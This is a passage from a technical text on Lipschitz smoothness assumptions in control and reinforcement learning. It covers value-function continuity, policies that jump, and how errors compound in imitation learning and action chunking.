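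For example, let the state be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and let the operator's action switch from 1 to 0 at the midpoint. This rule has no Lipschitz constant. The best L-Lipschitz imitation falls linearly from 1 to 0 around the midpoint and has an average error of 1/(4L). The table uses this error as the approximate training loss, with 10,000 samples, ε = 0.02, δ = 0.05 and the sharper count of policies.

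| L | Training loss | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The learner chooses L = 4, with a guaranteed loss of at most about 0.21 and an actual loss of about 0.06. With more data, the penalties shrink and the learner chooses classes with larger L. The list of classes is infinite, but the learner can stop at L = 512 here, because from that point on the penalty exceeds the largest possible loss, which is 1.

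Not knowing L in advance adds very little to the penalty. For L = 4, the term (k + 1) log 2 adds less than 0.001. Rounding L up to the next power of two can add more, since it may nearly double L. The same method works for the metric. A designer unsure how to weight velocity could try ten weights and give each a tenth of the failure probability, which adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the entropy term.

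Structural risk minimisation still requires an upper bound on the selected policy's Lipschitz constant, which has to be computed separately for a neural network. It also bounds only the average loss over states from the training distribution. The earlier conclusion that the right force at a particular unseen state lies within 0.3 newtons of a recorded force relied on the operator's Lipschitz constant of 3 newtons per unit, and structural risk minimisation can't replace that assumption.

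## Smooth dynamics, smooth values, and good policies that are not smooth

Work on learned control uses three different smoothness assumptions, and it is easy to slip from one to another.

- *Lipschitz dynamics and reward.* Similar actions in similar states lead to similar next states and similar rewards. Whether this holds depends on the machine and its task.
- *A Lipschitz value function.* Similar states have similar expected total rewards, either under a given policy or under the best one. This depends on the discount factor and the policy as well as the machine.
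- *A Lipschitz policy.* Similar states get similar actions. The designer can impose this.

Smooth dynamics do not guarantee smooth values, and even when both are smooth, the best policy may jump.

### Distances between random outcomes

When the cart's wheels slip unpredictably, the dynamics give a distribution over next states, so "similar next states" requires a distance between distributions. The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance W(μ, ν) from the bisimulation metrics, which is the smallest average distance achievable by pairing the outcomes of μ with those of ν. It also equals the largest difference between a function's average under μ and its average under ν, over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Proofs about values use this second form because it implies that if a value function has Lipschitz constant L, its averages under μ and ν differ by at most L·W(μ, ν).

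*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If the cart is certain to be at 1 metre after one action and at 1.001 metres after another, the total variation is 1, the largest possible value, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.001. Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta (2015), in *Policy gradient in Lipschitz Markov Decision Processes*, choose the Wasserstein distance for this reason. Deterministic dynamics are never Lipschitz in total variation if the next state depends on the current state or action. On a bounded state space, dynamics that are Lipschitz in total variation are also Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance.

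The usefulness of the Wasserstein distance depends on the underlying metric. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) compares two measures of model error, Wasserstein distance and total variation, with the resulting error in predicted value on 100,000 small random problems, each with an inaccurate model. The Wasserstein distance tracked the value error better than total variation did when nearby states had similar rewards, but had no advantage when rewards were random.

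### From smooth dynamics to smooth values

Let L_P be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in Wasserstein distance and L_r that of the reward, where the distance between two state–action pairs is the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions. *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making* (Rachelson and Lagoudakis, 2010) bounds the Lipschitz constant of Q^π(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then following π.

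1. With one step left, Q^π is just the reward, so its constant is L_r.
2. Suppose the constant with n steps left is L_n. The value of a state is Q^π(s, π(s)). Moving the state by one unit moves the action by at most L_π units, so the state's value changes by at most (1 + L_π)L_n.
3. With one more step, the reward contributes L_r. The distribution of next states moves by at most L_P per unit, and the discount factor multiplies the effect by γ. So L_{n+1} = L_r + γL_P(1 + L_π)L_n.
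4. This is a geometric series. If γL_P(1 + L_π) is below 1, it converges, and the constant of Q^π is at most

L_r / (1 − γL_P(1 + L_π)).

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives the dynamics separate Lipschitz constants for states and actions. The condition then becomes γK < 1, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop dynamics, so discounting has to shrink future rewards faster than trajectories can diverge.

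The condition fails easily. With γ = 0.99 and L_P = L_π = 1, the left-hand side is 1.98. With the same γ and L_P, L_π would have to be below about 0.01 to satisfy the condition.

*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) considers the ways to satisfy this condition and finds none realistic. A discount factor far below 1 makes the learner ignore the long run. A policy Lipschitz constant near zero means the controller hardly reacts to the state. An L_P below 1 means any two states move closer together whenever they receive the same actions. The cart rules this out under every metric, because two carts at rest in different places with their motors off stay where they are. Some current theory still starts from this assumption, including *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026).

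Rachelson and Lagoudakis stress that the value function may still be Lipschitz when the condition fails. For the cart under −2p − 3v, the condition fails in the original metric, where γK = 1.39. In the metric adapted to this policy, each step away from the limits multiplies distances by at most 0.9, so γK is at most 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. The value function's constant is then at most 0.5/(1 − 0.891), or about 4.6.

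### When values are rough

In other systems the value function does lose its smoothness. Maran and colleagues give an example with only one action, so the policy is as smooth as possible. The state s lies between −1 and 1, the reward equals s, and the next state is 1.15s, or the nearest end point if that is out of range. With γ = 0.75, the bound on the value function's slope is 1/(1 − 0.8625), about 7.27, and the slope at zero is exactly this. With γ = 0.9, γL_P is 1.035 and the slope at zero is infinite. The average slope is about 180 between 0 and 0.001, and about 1,100 between 0 and one millionth. States just right of zero drift to +1 and states just left of it drift to −1, and until they reach the end points, the gap between their rewards grows faster than discounting shrinks it.

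What survives is *Hölder continuity*, which means that the change in value is at most a constant times the distance raised to some power β between 0 and 1. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, prove this for bounded state spaces in which one closed-loop step multiplies expected distances by at most L. If L is below 1/γ, the value function is Lipschitz. If L is above 1/γ, it is Hölder continuous with

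β = ln(1/γ) / ln L.

To prove this, they let the bound on the distance grow by a factor of L per step until it reaches the diameter of the state space. In Maran and colleagues' example, β is 0.75. With L = 1.4 and γ = 0.99, β is 0.03, and the guarantee is too weak to be of practical use because two states have to be about 12 billion times closer to halve the bound on their difference in value.

The one-step constant L is a worst case. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) instead uses the *Lyapunov exponent* λ, the long-run rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. A small distance between trajectories grows roughly like e^(λt). The value function is Lipschitz at a starting state if λ is below ln(1/γ). The cart under −2p − 3v easily meets this condition because its trajectories converge.

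In chaotic systems, smooth dynamics and rewards do not guarantee a smooth value function. Harder and Peitz cite the rule x → 4x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1, with reward x. Both functions are polynomials, yet for any discount factor γ of at least one half the value function has no derivative anywhere. Learning methods that improve a policy by following the slope of the value function may therefore be estimating a slope that does not exist. Adding normally distributed noise to the state at every step makes the value function differentiable, but its slopes can become very steep as the noise gets smaller.

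### Errors in a learned model

The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics also limits how far ahead a learned model can predict. Suppose that for every state and action the model's distribution of next states is within Wasserstein distance Δ of the true one. Asadi and colleagues prove that for a fixed sequence of n actions the prediction error is at most

Δ(1 + K̄ + K̄² + … + K̄^(n−1)),

where K̄ is the smaller of two Lipschitz constants, the model's and the real system's. For a system with a single action, the error in the predicted value is at most γL_rΔ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK̄)) when γK̄ is below 1. With Δ = 0.01, L_r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this is 4.5 for K̄ = 0.9 and 49.5 for K̄ = 1. Both bounds are exact when the dynamics and reward are linear.

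Because K̄ is the smaller constant, a designer can reduce it by making the model smoother than the real dynamics, but a model that is too smooth cannot keep Δ small. Asadi and colleagues tested this on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They trained networks to predict the next state while capping the size of the weights. They then trained a policy inside each learned model and ran it on the real task. In both tasks, the best policies came from an intermediate cap.

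### The best policy can jump even when values are smooth

The value bound for the optimal policy does not contain L_π. If the action values at two states differ by at most x for every action, their maxima also differ by at most x. The maximum over actions can therefore replace the policy in the derivation, and the optimal value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r/(1 − γL_P), provided γL_P < 1. Here L_P only has to bound how much transitions differ between states under the same action. Asadi and colleagues, *DeepMDP* (2019) and *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) all prove versions of this result. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) obtains Hölder continuity under weaker conditions, which many operations research models meet.

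The result can hold and still give little information. For the cart, giving velocity a weight of 20 in the metric lowers L_P to 1.005, and the condition holds. The bound then allows the optimal value to change by 99 per metre, even though the total discounted reward never exceeds 100.

Rachelson and Lagoudakis show that when action values are Lipschitz, an action that is strictly best in one state remains best in nearby states. Suppose the best action's value exceeds the second best's by Δ_s, and the values have Lipschitz constant L_Q. Moving a distance ρ changes each action's value by at most L_Qρ, so the gap shrinks by at most 2L_Qρ and the same action remains the best within a radius of Δ_s/(2L_Q). With finitely many actions, the policy that picks the best one is constant over regions and jumps at their borders, where Δ_s falls to zero.

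They used this radius to learn to balance a pendulum by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing. Each policy consisted of 8,000 balls, with one action per ball. A few large balls quickly filled the broad central stripes, while many small ones covered the areas where the actions were almost equally good. All five learned policies kept the pendulum up. They based the radius on a cautious guess because the true constants are rarely known.

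*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) constructs systems with one state variable and two actions, in which the dynamics for each action are piecewise linear with at most three pieces. The number of regions in the optimal policy grows exponentially with the effective horizon, and any neural network of polynomial size gives a suboptimal policy.

### Passing an obstacle

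A vehicle is driving towards an obstacle. Its state x is its sideways position relative to the obstacle's centre, and its starting position is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The action ranges from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right). The best action is −1 when the vehicle is to the left of the obstacle's centre and +1 when it is to the right.

A continuous deterministic policy that chooses −1 at the left edge and +1 at the right edge must, by the intermediate value theorem, choose 0 somewhere in between, where it steers straight ahead. With L = 20, the best such policy applies 20x, capped at ±1. Its action is weaker than it should be whenever x is within 0.05 of the centre, which is 5% of starts.

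In closed loop, the vehicle can recover from a weak first action. Suppose it has ten steps before it reaches the obstacle, full steering moves it 0.05 sideways per step, and it must end up at least 0.3 from the centre. Under the policy with L = 20, an offset smaller than 0.05 doubles at every step. Only the 0.16% of vehicles that start within 0.0016 of the centre collide.

No continuous deterministic policy reduces this to zero. A vehicle can move at most 0.5 sideways in ten steps, so one that starts at −1 finishes on the left and one that starts at +1 finishes on the right. The final position depends continuously on the starting position, so some starting position between them leads to a collision. The policy that jumps at the centre line moves every vehicle 0.5 outwards and never collides.

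### Choosing at random

A randomised policy can be Lipschitz even if it never steers straight ahead. For example, a policy can choose +1 with probability (1 + Lx)/2, kept between 0 and 1, and −1 otherwise. Turning its action distribution at x into the one at x′ requires moving a probability of at most L|x − x′|/2 over a distance of 2, so the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most L|x − x′|. The covering argument applies to this class as before.

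With L = 5, a vehicle that chooses at random once and keeps to that choice for all ten steps never collides. The choice is random only within 0.2 of the centre, and a vehicle that crosses over from there still ends up at least 0.3 from the centre on the other side. A modest Lipschitz constant is therefore enough for this randomised policy, although no deterministic policy can avoid collisions with any constant.

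If the vehicle draws again at every step, it may *dither*, switching back and forth between left and right. Starting from the exact centre with L = 5, it then collides 19% of the time. To avoid this, the controller has to store its first draw, which becomes part of the state. No continuous path leads from "left" to "right" in this larger state space, so the intermediate value theorem no longer applies. Diffusion policies imitate an expert by drawing actions from a learned distribution. They usually draw a short sequence of actions at a time, which also reduces dithering.

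### Full force one way, then the other

Jumps also appear when no obstacle separates the good actions. Suppose the cart starts at rest one metre to the left of the middle of the track and has to come to rest in the middle as quickly as possible. The fastest method is to apply +10 newtons for two steps, hold the top speed of 2 metres per second for three steps, and apply −10 newtons for two steps. This brings the cart to rest in the middle after 0.7 seconds. Under the linear policy −2p − 3v, it is still 23 centimetres away after two seconds.

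Engineers call this *bang-bang control*. Over a short step, the effect of the force on the remaining time is nearly proportional to the force, so an extreme force is almost always best. The force switches direction when the remaining distance equals the braking distance, v²/20. Two states on either side of this switching curve can be arbitrarily close and still need forces that differ by 20 newtons, so the policy has no Lipschitz constant.

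The minimum time is not Lipschitz either. If the cart starts to brake one centimetre too late, it overshoots by a centimetre and needs another 0.063 seconds to come back. If it brakes a tenth of a millimetre too late, it needs another 0.0063 seconds. Each time the distance shrinks by a factor of 100, the delay shrinks only by a factor of ten, so the delay per unit of distance has no upper limit.

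*Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) notes that constraints can produce such switching rules even in problems with few variables, and that closeness in the maximum norm is then the wrong goal. Every continuous policy, however steep, differs from the best action by at least 1 somewhere near the obstacle's centre. The paper instead requires that, under the optimal policy, the state has zero probability of being exactly at a jump in the policy when the controller acts. The obstacle example satisfies this condition because a uniformly distributed start has zero probability of lying exactly on the centre line. The time-optimal cart in continuous time does not satisfy it, because the cart's final braking path runs along the switching curve.

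### How steep the policy class should be

Raising L brings the class closer to a policy that jumps, but also makes the class larger. The table shows both effects for deterministic policies in the obstacle example. The last two columns give the leading growth of the entropy under the sharper count, relative to L = 1.

| L | Starts with a weaker action | Starts that end in a collision | Entropy, one state variable | Entropy, six state variables |
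|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 18% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 3.4% | 5 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.16% | 20 | 64 million |

For a single decision, with the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the approximation error is 1/(4L). With one state variable, chaining gives a bound on the estimation error that scales like √(L/N). The sum of the two is smallest when L grows like N^(1/3), and this minimum falls like N^(−1/3). With a thousand times as much data, the best Lipschitz constant is therefore ten times as large, and the sum falls to a tenth of its previous value.

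With six state variables and a jump across a flat boundary, the bound on the estimation error scales as L·N^(−1/6). The L that minimises the total error bound then grows only as N^(1/12), and halving that bound takes 4,096 times as much data.

This penalty comes from using smooth policies to imitate a jump. A designer who knows there is one switch can use the class of policies that steer left below some threshold and right above it. This class has VC dimension 1 and contains the best policy. The Lipschitz class is more useful when the designer doesn't know where the jumps are, or whether there are any.

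### Smoothness above a chosen scale

Jumps in the value function need a different remedy. Several learning methods, including the one in *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (2019), assume that the optimal action-values Q* are Lipschitz. In *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces*, Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2023) argue that this assumption is false in many typical tasks, because navigation and robotics tasks often give a reward for reaching a goal.

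Their example is a swimmer in a river with a large reward at position 1 and a small one at −1. Each step adds the swimmer's stroke to the position and subtracts the river's current, so the dynamics are Lipschitz. Suppose the swimmer can gain at most 0.1 per step towards the large reward, that this reward is 1, and that γ is 0.9. The optimal value is 0.9 when the goal is one step away, 0.81 when it is two steps away, and so on, with a jump wherever the number of steps changes. This example violates the assumption that the reward is Lipschitz. Random noise in the movement smooths out the jumps, but if the noise is small compared with a step, the slopes stay very steep.

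Gottesman and colleagues therefore ignore changes over distances shorter than a chosen scale α. The coarse-grained constant is

L_α = the largest value of |Q*(x) − Q*(x′)| / d(x, x′) over all pairs x, x′ at least α apart,

where x and x′ are state–action pairs. For any bounded function and any α above zero, L_α is finite. It falls as α grows, and as α shrinks to zero it approaches the ordinary Lipschitz constant. For the swimmer's state values, L_α is about 1.9 at α = 0.1 and 0.94 at α = 0.5, while the ordinary constant is infinite.

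They can also bound L_α without knowing Q*. Suppose that from any state the controller can reach every other state within a distance d_min in at most k steps. From the worse of two such states, it can then move to the better one in at most k steps and continue from there. If no reward is negative, the two optimal values differ by at most (1 − γ^k) times the highest value. L_α at α = d_min is therefore at most twice that limit divided by d_min. For the swimmer, this bound is 2, close to the true value of 1.9.

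Data can also bound L_α from above, which is impossible for an ordinary Lipschitz constant, but only if there is a limit on how much neighbouring values differ. The reachability assumption provides that limit. It also restricts which metrics can be used. Straight-line distance in a maze can violate it, because two points on opposite sides of a wall are close but may be many steps apart.

Gottesman and colleagues ran the 2019 method on the swimmer's task for 50 episodes with different values in place of the Lipschitz constant. It collected the most reward with a value of about 1, which matched the steepest coarse-grained slope. It explored too much with larger values, and its results were poor and erratic with smaller ones.

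The coarse-grained bounds help most when data are sparse, because they can be much tighter than Lipschitz bounds far from any observed point. Close to an observed point they are looser, and a gap of about 2αL_α remains even with unlimited data, unless the learner combines several scales. The proven gain for learning is small. For the exploration method ZoomRL, the regret bound improves for at least the first 2/(3α) episodes if L_α is at most half the ordinary Lipschitz constant. At α = 0.01, that is 66 episodes.

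Coarse-graining works for the swimmer because each jump in value is small, but it helps much less with a policy that jumps across its whole range. The best policy for the obstacle changes by 2 at the centre line, so its coarse-grained constant is 2/α. The corresponding bound on a jump is 2αL_α = 4, which is vacuous because it is twice the range of the steering.

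## Copying an expert: what smoothness guarantees and where errors still grow

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy an expert, using recordings of the states the expert met and the actions the expert chose. In the strictest setting, the learner has no model of the dynamics, gets no practice runs and, unlike in some online methods, cannot query the expert about new states. The most common approach, *behaviour cloning*, applies ordinary supervised learning to the recordings.

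The covering argument can ensure that such a learner is accurate on average in the states the expert visits. But once the learner is in control, its mistakes take it to other states, and small errors in its actions can compound. Lipschitz assumptions limit this growth if the demonstrations cover the state space closely, but otherwise may not limit it at all.

### A guarantee from nearby demonstrations

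*Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* bounds the learner's action error in every state of a region, rather than on average. Let α* be the expert's Lipschitz constant and α an upper bound on the learner's. Suppose every state x in the region lies within a distance r of its nearest recorded state, x_i.

1. Between x and x_i, the learner's action changes by at most αr.
2. At x_i, the learner's action differs from the expert's by at most ε_train, the largest training error in any recorded state.
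3. Between x_i and x, the expert's action changes by at most α*r.

Adding these up, the learner's action in state x differs from the expert's by at most

(α + α*) r + ε_train.

The proof uses no statistics, but it needs an upper bound on the expert's Lipschitz constant, which data can refute but not confirm. It also needs the largest training error, whereas most training methods minimise the average. Raising α lowers ε_train by making the recordings easier to fit, but it also increases the first term.

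Suppose the cart's operator follows the rule −2p − 3v, which has a Lipschitz constant of 3. The learner's rule also has a constant of at most 3 and matches every recorded force exactly. If r is 0.08, the learner's force is within 0.48 newtons of the operator's in every state.

To find out how many demonstrations this takes, suppose each one starts from a state drawn uniformly at random from the cart's rectangle. Divide the rectangle into 10,000 squares with sides of 0.04. Two states in the same square are at most 0.08 apart, so it is enough for every square to contain a starting state. The chance that N demonstrations all miss a given square is (1 − 1/10,000)^N. By the union bound, the chance that they miss at least one square is at most 10,000 times that. About 122,000 demonstrations bring this bound down to 5%.

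The paper's proof uses overlapping balls and a longer formula, but the idea is the same. The expert steers every run towards the middle of the rectangle, so the later states of each demonstration are of limited help, and squares near the edge depend mostly on the starting states. With d state variables the number of cells grows like (1/r)^d, so this guarantee is also subject to the curse of dimensionality. By contrast, if the operator's rule were known to be linear, two recorded states would be enough to find both gains.

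### From action error to bounded regret

A bound on the action error in a region is useful only while the system stays in that region. The paper considers an expert who minimises a discounted cost that is zero only at a target state. Under further conditions on the cost and the discount factor, each step the expert takes multiplies the distance to the target by at most some q below 1.

Let the region contain all states within a distance R of the target, and let the learner's action error there be at most ε. One step under the learner leads to a state at most qR + L_u ε from the target. The system therefore never leaves the region if

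ε ≤ (1 − q)R / L_u.

If the sensor readings are off by up to ζ, the learner's action can shift by up to a further αζ, so ε + αζ must satisfy the same limit.

For the cart, we can use the metric adapted to −2p − 3v, which gives q = 0.9 and L_u = 0.2. A region of radius 1 fits inside the rectangle, which limits ε to 0.5 newtons. The 122,000 demonstrations just meet this limit, but they only guarantee that the cart ends up within L_u ε/(1 − q) = 0.96 of the target, barely inside the region. Halving r halves this distance and requires about 4.5 times as many demonstrations.

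The paper also bounds the regret, here the learner's extra discounted cost from the worst starting state. The bound is a multiple of ε plus a multiple of ε², with no factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. It also assumes that neighbouring trajectories converge exponentially under every Lipschitz policy this close to the expert's. Choosing actions close to the expert's does not guarantee this, because a policy can stay within half a newton of the expert everywhere and still have the wrong slope over short distances.

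### What a tight Lipschitz limit costs

The same paper tests these ideas on a simulated vehicle whose four state variables are its position and velocity in two directions. The expert is a linear controller that follows a reference path and has a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. The learning algorithm chooses actions at randomly placed points, and limits the difference between the actions at neighbouring points to α times the distance between those points.

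With α = 1, the learner reproduced the expert's policy because the limit was above the expert's own constant. With α = 0.1, the learner could not react strongly enough and followed the path poorly. When the measurements were wrong by up to 0.5, the expert and the α = 1 learner both did worse, while the α = 0.1 learner's performance hardly changed.

As α rises towards 0.51, the regret falls but measurement errors do more harm. Above 0.51 neither changes, because the limit no longer affects the learned policy. Limits of 50 and 0.5 showed the same pattern for a simulated wheeled robot whose expert had a Lipschitz constant of 16.65.

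The paper describes this as a trade-off between normal performance and robustness. It measures robustness by comparing a policy's performance with and without noise. By that measure, a policy with α = 0, which ignores the sensors, is perfectly robust. A low constant is therefore useful only if the policy can still do the task.

### Smooth systems in which errors grow exponentially

Expert demonstrations rarely cover the whole state space. A good driver, for example, almost never leaves the road. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that without full coverage, imitation can fail badly even when the expert, the dynamics and the learner are all smooth and the dynamics dampen every disturbance.

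Their notion of damping is *exponential incremental input-to-state stability*. Take two runs of the same system with different starting states x₁ and x₁′ and different actions u_k and u_k′. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 for which the states after t steps always satisfy

|x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}| ≤ Cρᵗ |x₁ − x₁′| + C Σ ρ^(t−k) |u_k − u_k′|,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to t. The effect of any one disturbance therefore fades exponentially. A marble rolling in a bowl of syrup behaves like this. The cart with its motor off does not.

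Simchowitz and colleagues require this property both of the dynamics alone (*open loop*) and of the dynamics with the expert in control. They measure training error as the typical distance between the learner's and the expert's actions in states the expert visits, summed over the run. *Execution error* is the extra expected cost when the learner is in control.

Their theorem covers learners whose average action is L-Lipschitz in the state, with curvature of at most M, and whose random noise, if any, is the same in every state. It describes a family of problems in which n demonstrations are enough for a training error of order ε_n, where ε_n shrinks as a power of n. For every method that produces such policies, the family contains a problem with an execution error of at least a constant times

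min(1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²)).

The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps, 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200 steps. More demonstrations still help at any fixed horizon, but if ε_n falls like n^(−1/3), making up for a factor of 130 takes more than two million times as many demonstrations.

The result applies however a method uses the demonstrations, including behaviour cloning, methods that first infer the expert's goals, and reinforcement learning from recorded data, even if the learner knows the cost function. However, an L-Lipschitz policy may have sharp kinks, which means unlimited curvature, and the term 1/(ML²) falls to zero as M grows. The theorem therefore gives no fixed lower bound for the class of all L-Lipschitz policies.

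Earlier theory is more encouraging for discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, where errors grow at most polynomially with the horizon. But it assumes that the learner chooses exactly the expert's action most of the time, which can't be guaranteed with real-valued actions. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner given n exact samples of a 1-Lipschitz rule on an interval can come within about 1/n of the right action, but in the worst case almost never matches it exactly.

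### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The core of the proof is a pair of linear systems, each with a state (x, y) and an action (u, w). For one choice of the constants, the systems and their experts are as follows.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.5x + 0.75y + u | −0.875x + 0.75y + u |
| Next y | −0.75x + w | w |
| Expert's u | −1.5x − 0.75y | 0.875x − 0.75y |
| Expert's w | 0.75x | 0 |

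Both systems are stable without control, and both experts bring the state to zero in one step. Whenever x is zero, the two systems respond identically and the two experts choose the same action. The learner therefore cannot tell which system it is in from demonstrations that start with x = 0.

A learner that copies the expert on these demonstrations uses u = ax − 0.75y, where the data do not determine the slope a. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a in System 1 and by a − 0.875 in System 2. To keep x from growing, a must be between −2.5 and −0.5 in System 1, and between −0.125 and 1.875 in System 2. No value satisfies both, and the best compromise, a = −0.3125, multiplies the size of x by about 1.19 per step in either system, or by about 5,400 in 50 steps.

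Copying the expert destabilises a system that is stable when left alone. In System 1, the uncontrolled y pulls x back towards zero. The expert's response −0.75y cancels that pull, which does no harm because the expert also corrects x directly. The learner copies the cancellation but has not learned the correction. Applying no control would be safe in both systems, but it would be a poor copy of the expert.

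So far x starts at exactly zero, so multiplying it by 5,400 has no effect. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add a second region of starting states, where the right first action depends on an unknown curved function. The expert's first action takes the state to zero, where it stays. The learner's estimate of the function is accurate only to about ε_n, so its first action leaves a small error in x, which then grows. Smooth transitions join the two regions and preserve the stability of the whole system.

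The proof uses the fact that a smooth policy is nearly linear close to zero, so a single slope a describes it there. It depends just as much on the learner not knowing the dynamics. A learner that knew them could consider only policies that are stable in that system, and its execution error would then be at most a constant times its training error, whatever the horizon.

The situation is worse if the dynamics may be unstable in open loop. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to min(2^H ε_n, 1) in this case for every kind of policy, including ones with memory. Their proof requires the number of state variables to grow with the logarithm of the horizon, and a horizon of 50 steps needs 37 variables.

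### Why the two results are compatible

One paper proves that a smooth learner's regret stays in proportion to its action error, and the other proves that a smooth learner's errors can grow exponentially. The papers differ in what they assume about the demonstrations and in how they measure the learner's error.

| | Nearest-neighbour guarantee | Exponential lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | within r of every state in the region | none near most states with x ≠ 0 |
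| Measure of error | largest action error anywhere in the region | typical action error where the expert goes |
| Stability | under the expert, and under policies close to the expert's | in open loop and under the expert |
| Effect of the horizon | no exponential factor | a factor of at least 1.05^H, up to a cap |

In the pair of systems, a learner can match every demonstration with x = 0 perfectly, but at the state (1, 0) even the best compromise for u is wrong by 1.19. More demonstrations of the same kind would not reduce this error, because none of them would be near that state. The nearest-neighbour bound still holds, but it gives little information because r stays large.

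A lemma that Simchowitz and colleagues take from earlier work connects the two cases. Suppose the expert's closed loop is stable with constants C and ρ. If the learner's action is within (1 − ρ)ε/C of the expert's at every point within ε of the expert's trajectory, then the learner stays within ε of that trajectory. If the learner's policy has the wrong slope between two recorded states, a tiny error can still grow exponentially at first. Close coverage by the recorded states limits this growth, because over larger distances the learner's actions have to follow the expert's.

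This protection requires enough demonstrations to cover the region. How many that takes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, whereas the lower bound grows exponentially with the horizon.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that behaviour cloning can work with less complete coverage if the expert's states are *well spread*, meaning that they have a probability density whose logarithm changes at a limited rate over almost all of their range. If the expert's closed loop is also stable and both policies have limited curvature, the execution error is at most a constant times H times the training error, plus a small term for the edges of the distribution. Well-spread data include small displacements in every direction around the expert's usual path. A learner with the wrong slope would make noticeable errors on those data, so a small average error implies roughly correct slopes.

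One way to get such data is to disturb the system while the expert controls it and record the expert's corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues expect their proof to extend to this practice but leave the details to future work.

### Policies that avoid the growth

A smaller example shows how a more complicated policy can avoid this error growth. Suppose the next state is either 1.2x + u or −1.2x + u, where the sign is fixed but unknown to the learner. A smooth policy with slope k near x = 0 multiplies small errors by 1.2 + k in one case and by k − 1.2 in the other. At least one of these factors has size 1.2 or more, and at that rate an error grows about 9,100-fold in 50 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues describe three kinds of policy that do better.

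- *Policies with memory.* The controller alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x. One of its first two actions has the right sign and brings the state to exactly zero. A wrong first action multiplies the error by 2.4, but only once. A controller could also watch how the system responds to its first action and work out the sign.
- *Policies with state-dependent randomness.* The controller flips a coin at every step to choose between 1.2x and −1.2x. Each flip has an even chance of bringing the state to zero, and otherwise multiplies the error by 2.4. If the cost of an error cannot exceed 1, an initial error of 0.0001 never leads to an expected cost above 0.0007 in any step.
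- *Policies that are not smooth.* The controller uses 1.2x in some bands of distance from zero and −1.2x in the bands between them. After at most two wrong actions the state is in the next band out, where the sign is right. The error never grows by more than a factor of 5.76, but the policy jumps at the edge of every band, and the bands become ever narrower towards zero.

The coin-flipping policy is Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance with a constant of 1.2, so it belongs to the class of randomised Lipschitz policies to which the covering argument applies. A Lipschitz limit on the distribution of actions therefore does not by itself force errors to grow. The growth in this example comes from combining a smooth average action with noise that is the same in every state.

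Randomness only partly solves the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a much broader class of random policies with smooth averages. When rare large errors are given extra weight, the execution error can still shrink more slowly than the training error as data accumulate, though it need not grow exponentially without limit.

They also trained several kinds of policy on 8,192 demonstrations from a version of their hard system with four state variables, and ran them for up to 32 steps. As ordinary behaviour cloning trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in runs rose. A diffusion policy strayed less, and less still when it produced four or eight actions at a time and carried them out without observing the state again. Purely random actions caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and random actions eventually outperformed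 all the learned policies. The experiment confirms the mechanism in a system built to display it, but does not show how often real machines behave this way.

### Acting on older observations

Almost all large robot-learning projects now use *action chunking*, which means producing several actions from one observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares its effect on compounding errors with that of a simple delay.

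They assume that the dynamics are 1-Lipschitz in both state and action and that all policies are 1-Lipschitz, so the closed-loop constant K is 2. In their example, a policy that reacts to the current state has a small training error ε but loses an amount of order 2^H ε. This result is weaker than the lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues because it shows only that one particular policy fails, not that every smooth learner does.

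When a policy chooses actions in chunks of k, every action in a chunk depends on the state at the start of that chunk. If that state is off by e, then, apart from the training error, each action is off by at most e and the state after k steps is off by at most (k + 1)e. Over H steps there are H/k chunks, so the loss is at most of order (k + 1)^(H/k) ε.

| Actions per chunk | Growth factor over 50 steps |
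|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 60 million |
| 10 | 160,000 |
| 25 | 676 |

Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step but base it on the observation from k steps earlier. In this theory, chunking helps because it uses older observations, which contain less accumulated error, and not because it makes fewer decisions.

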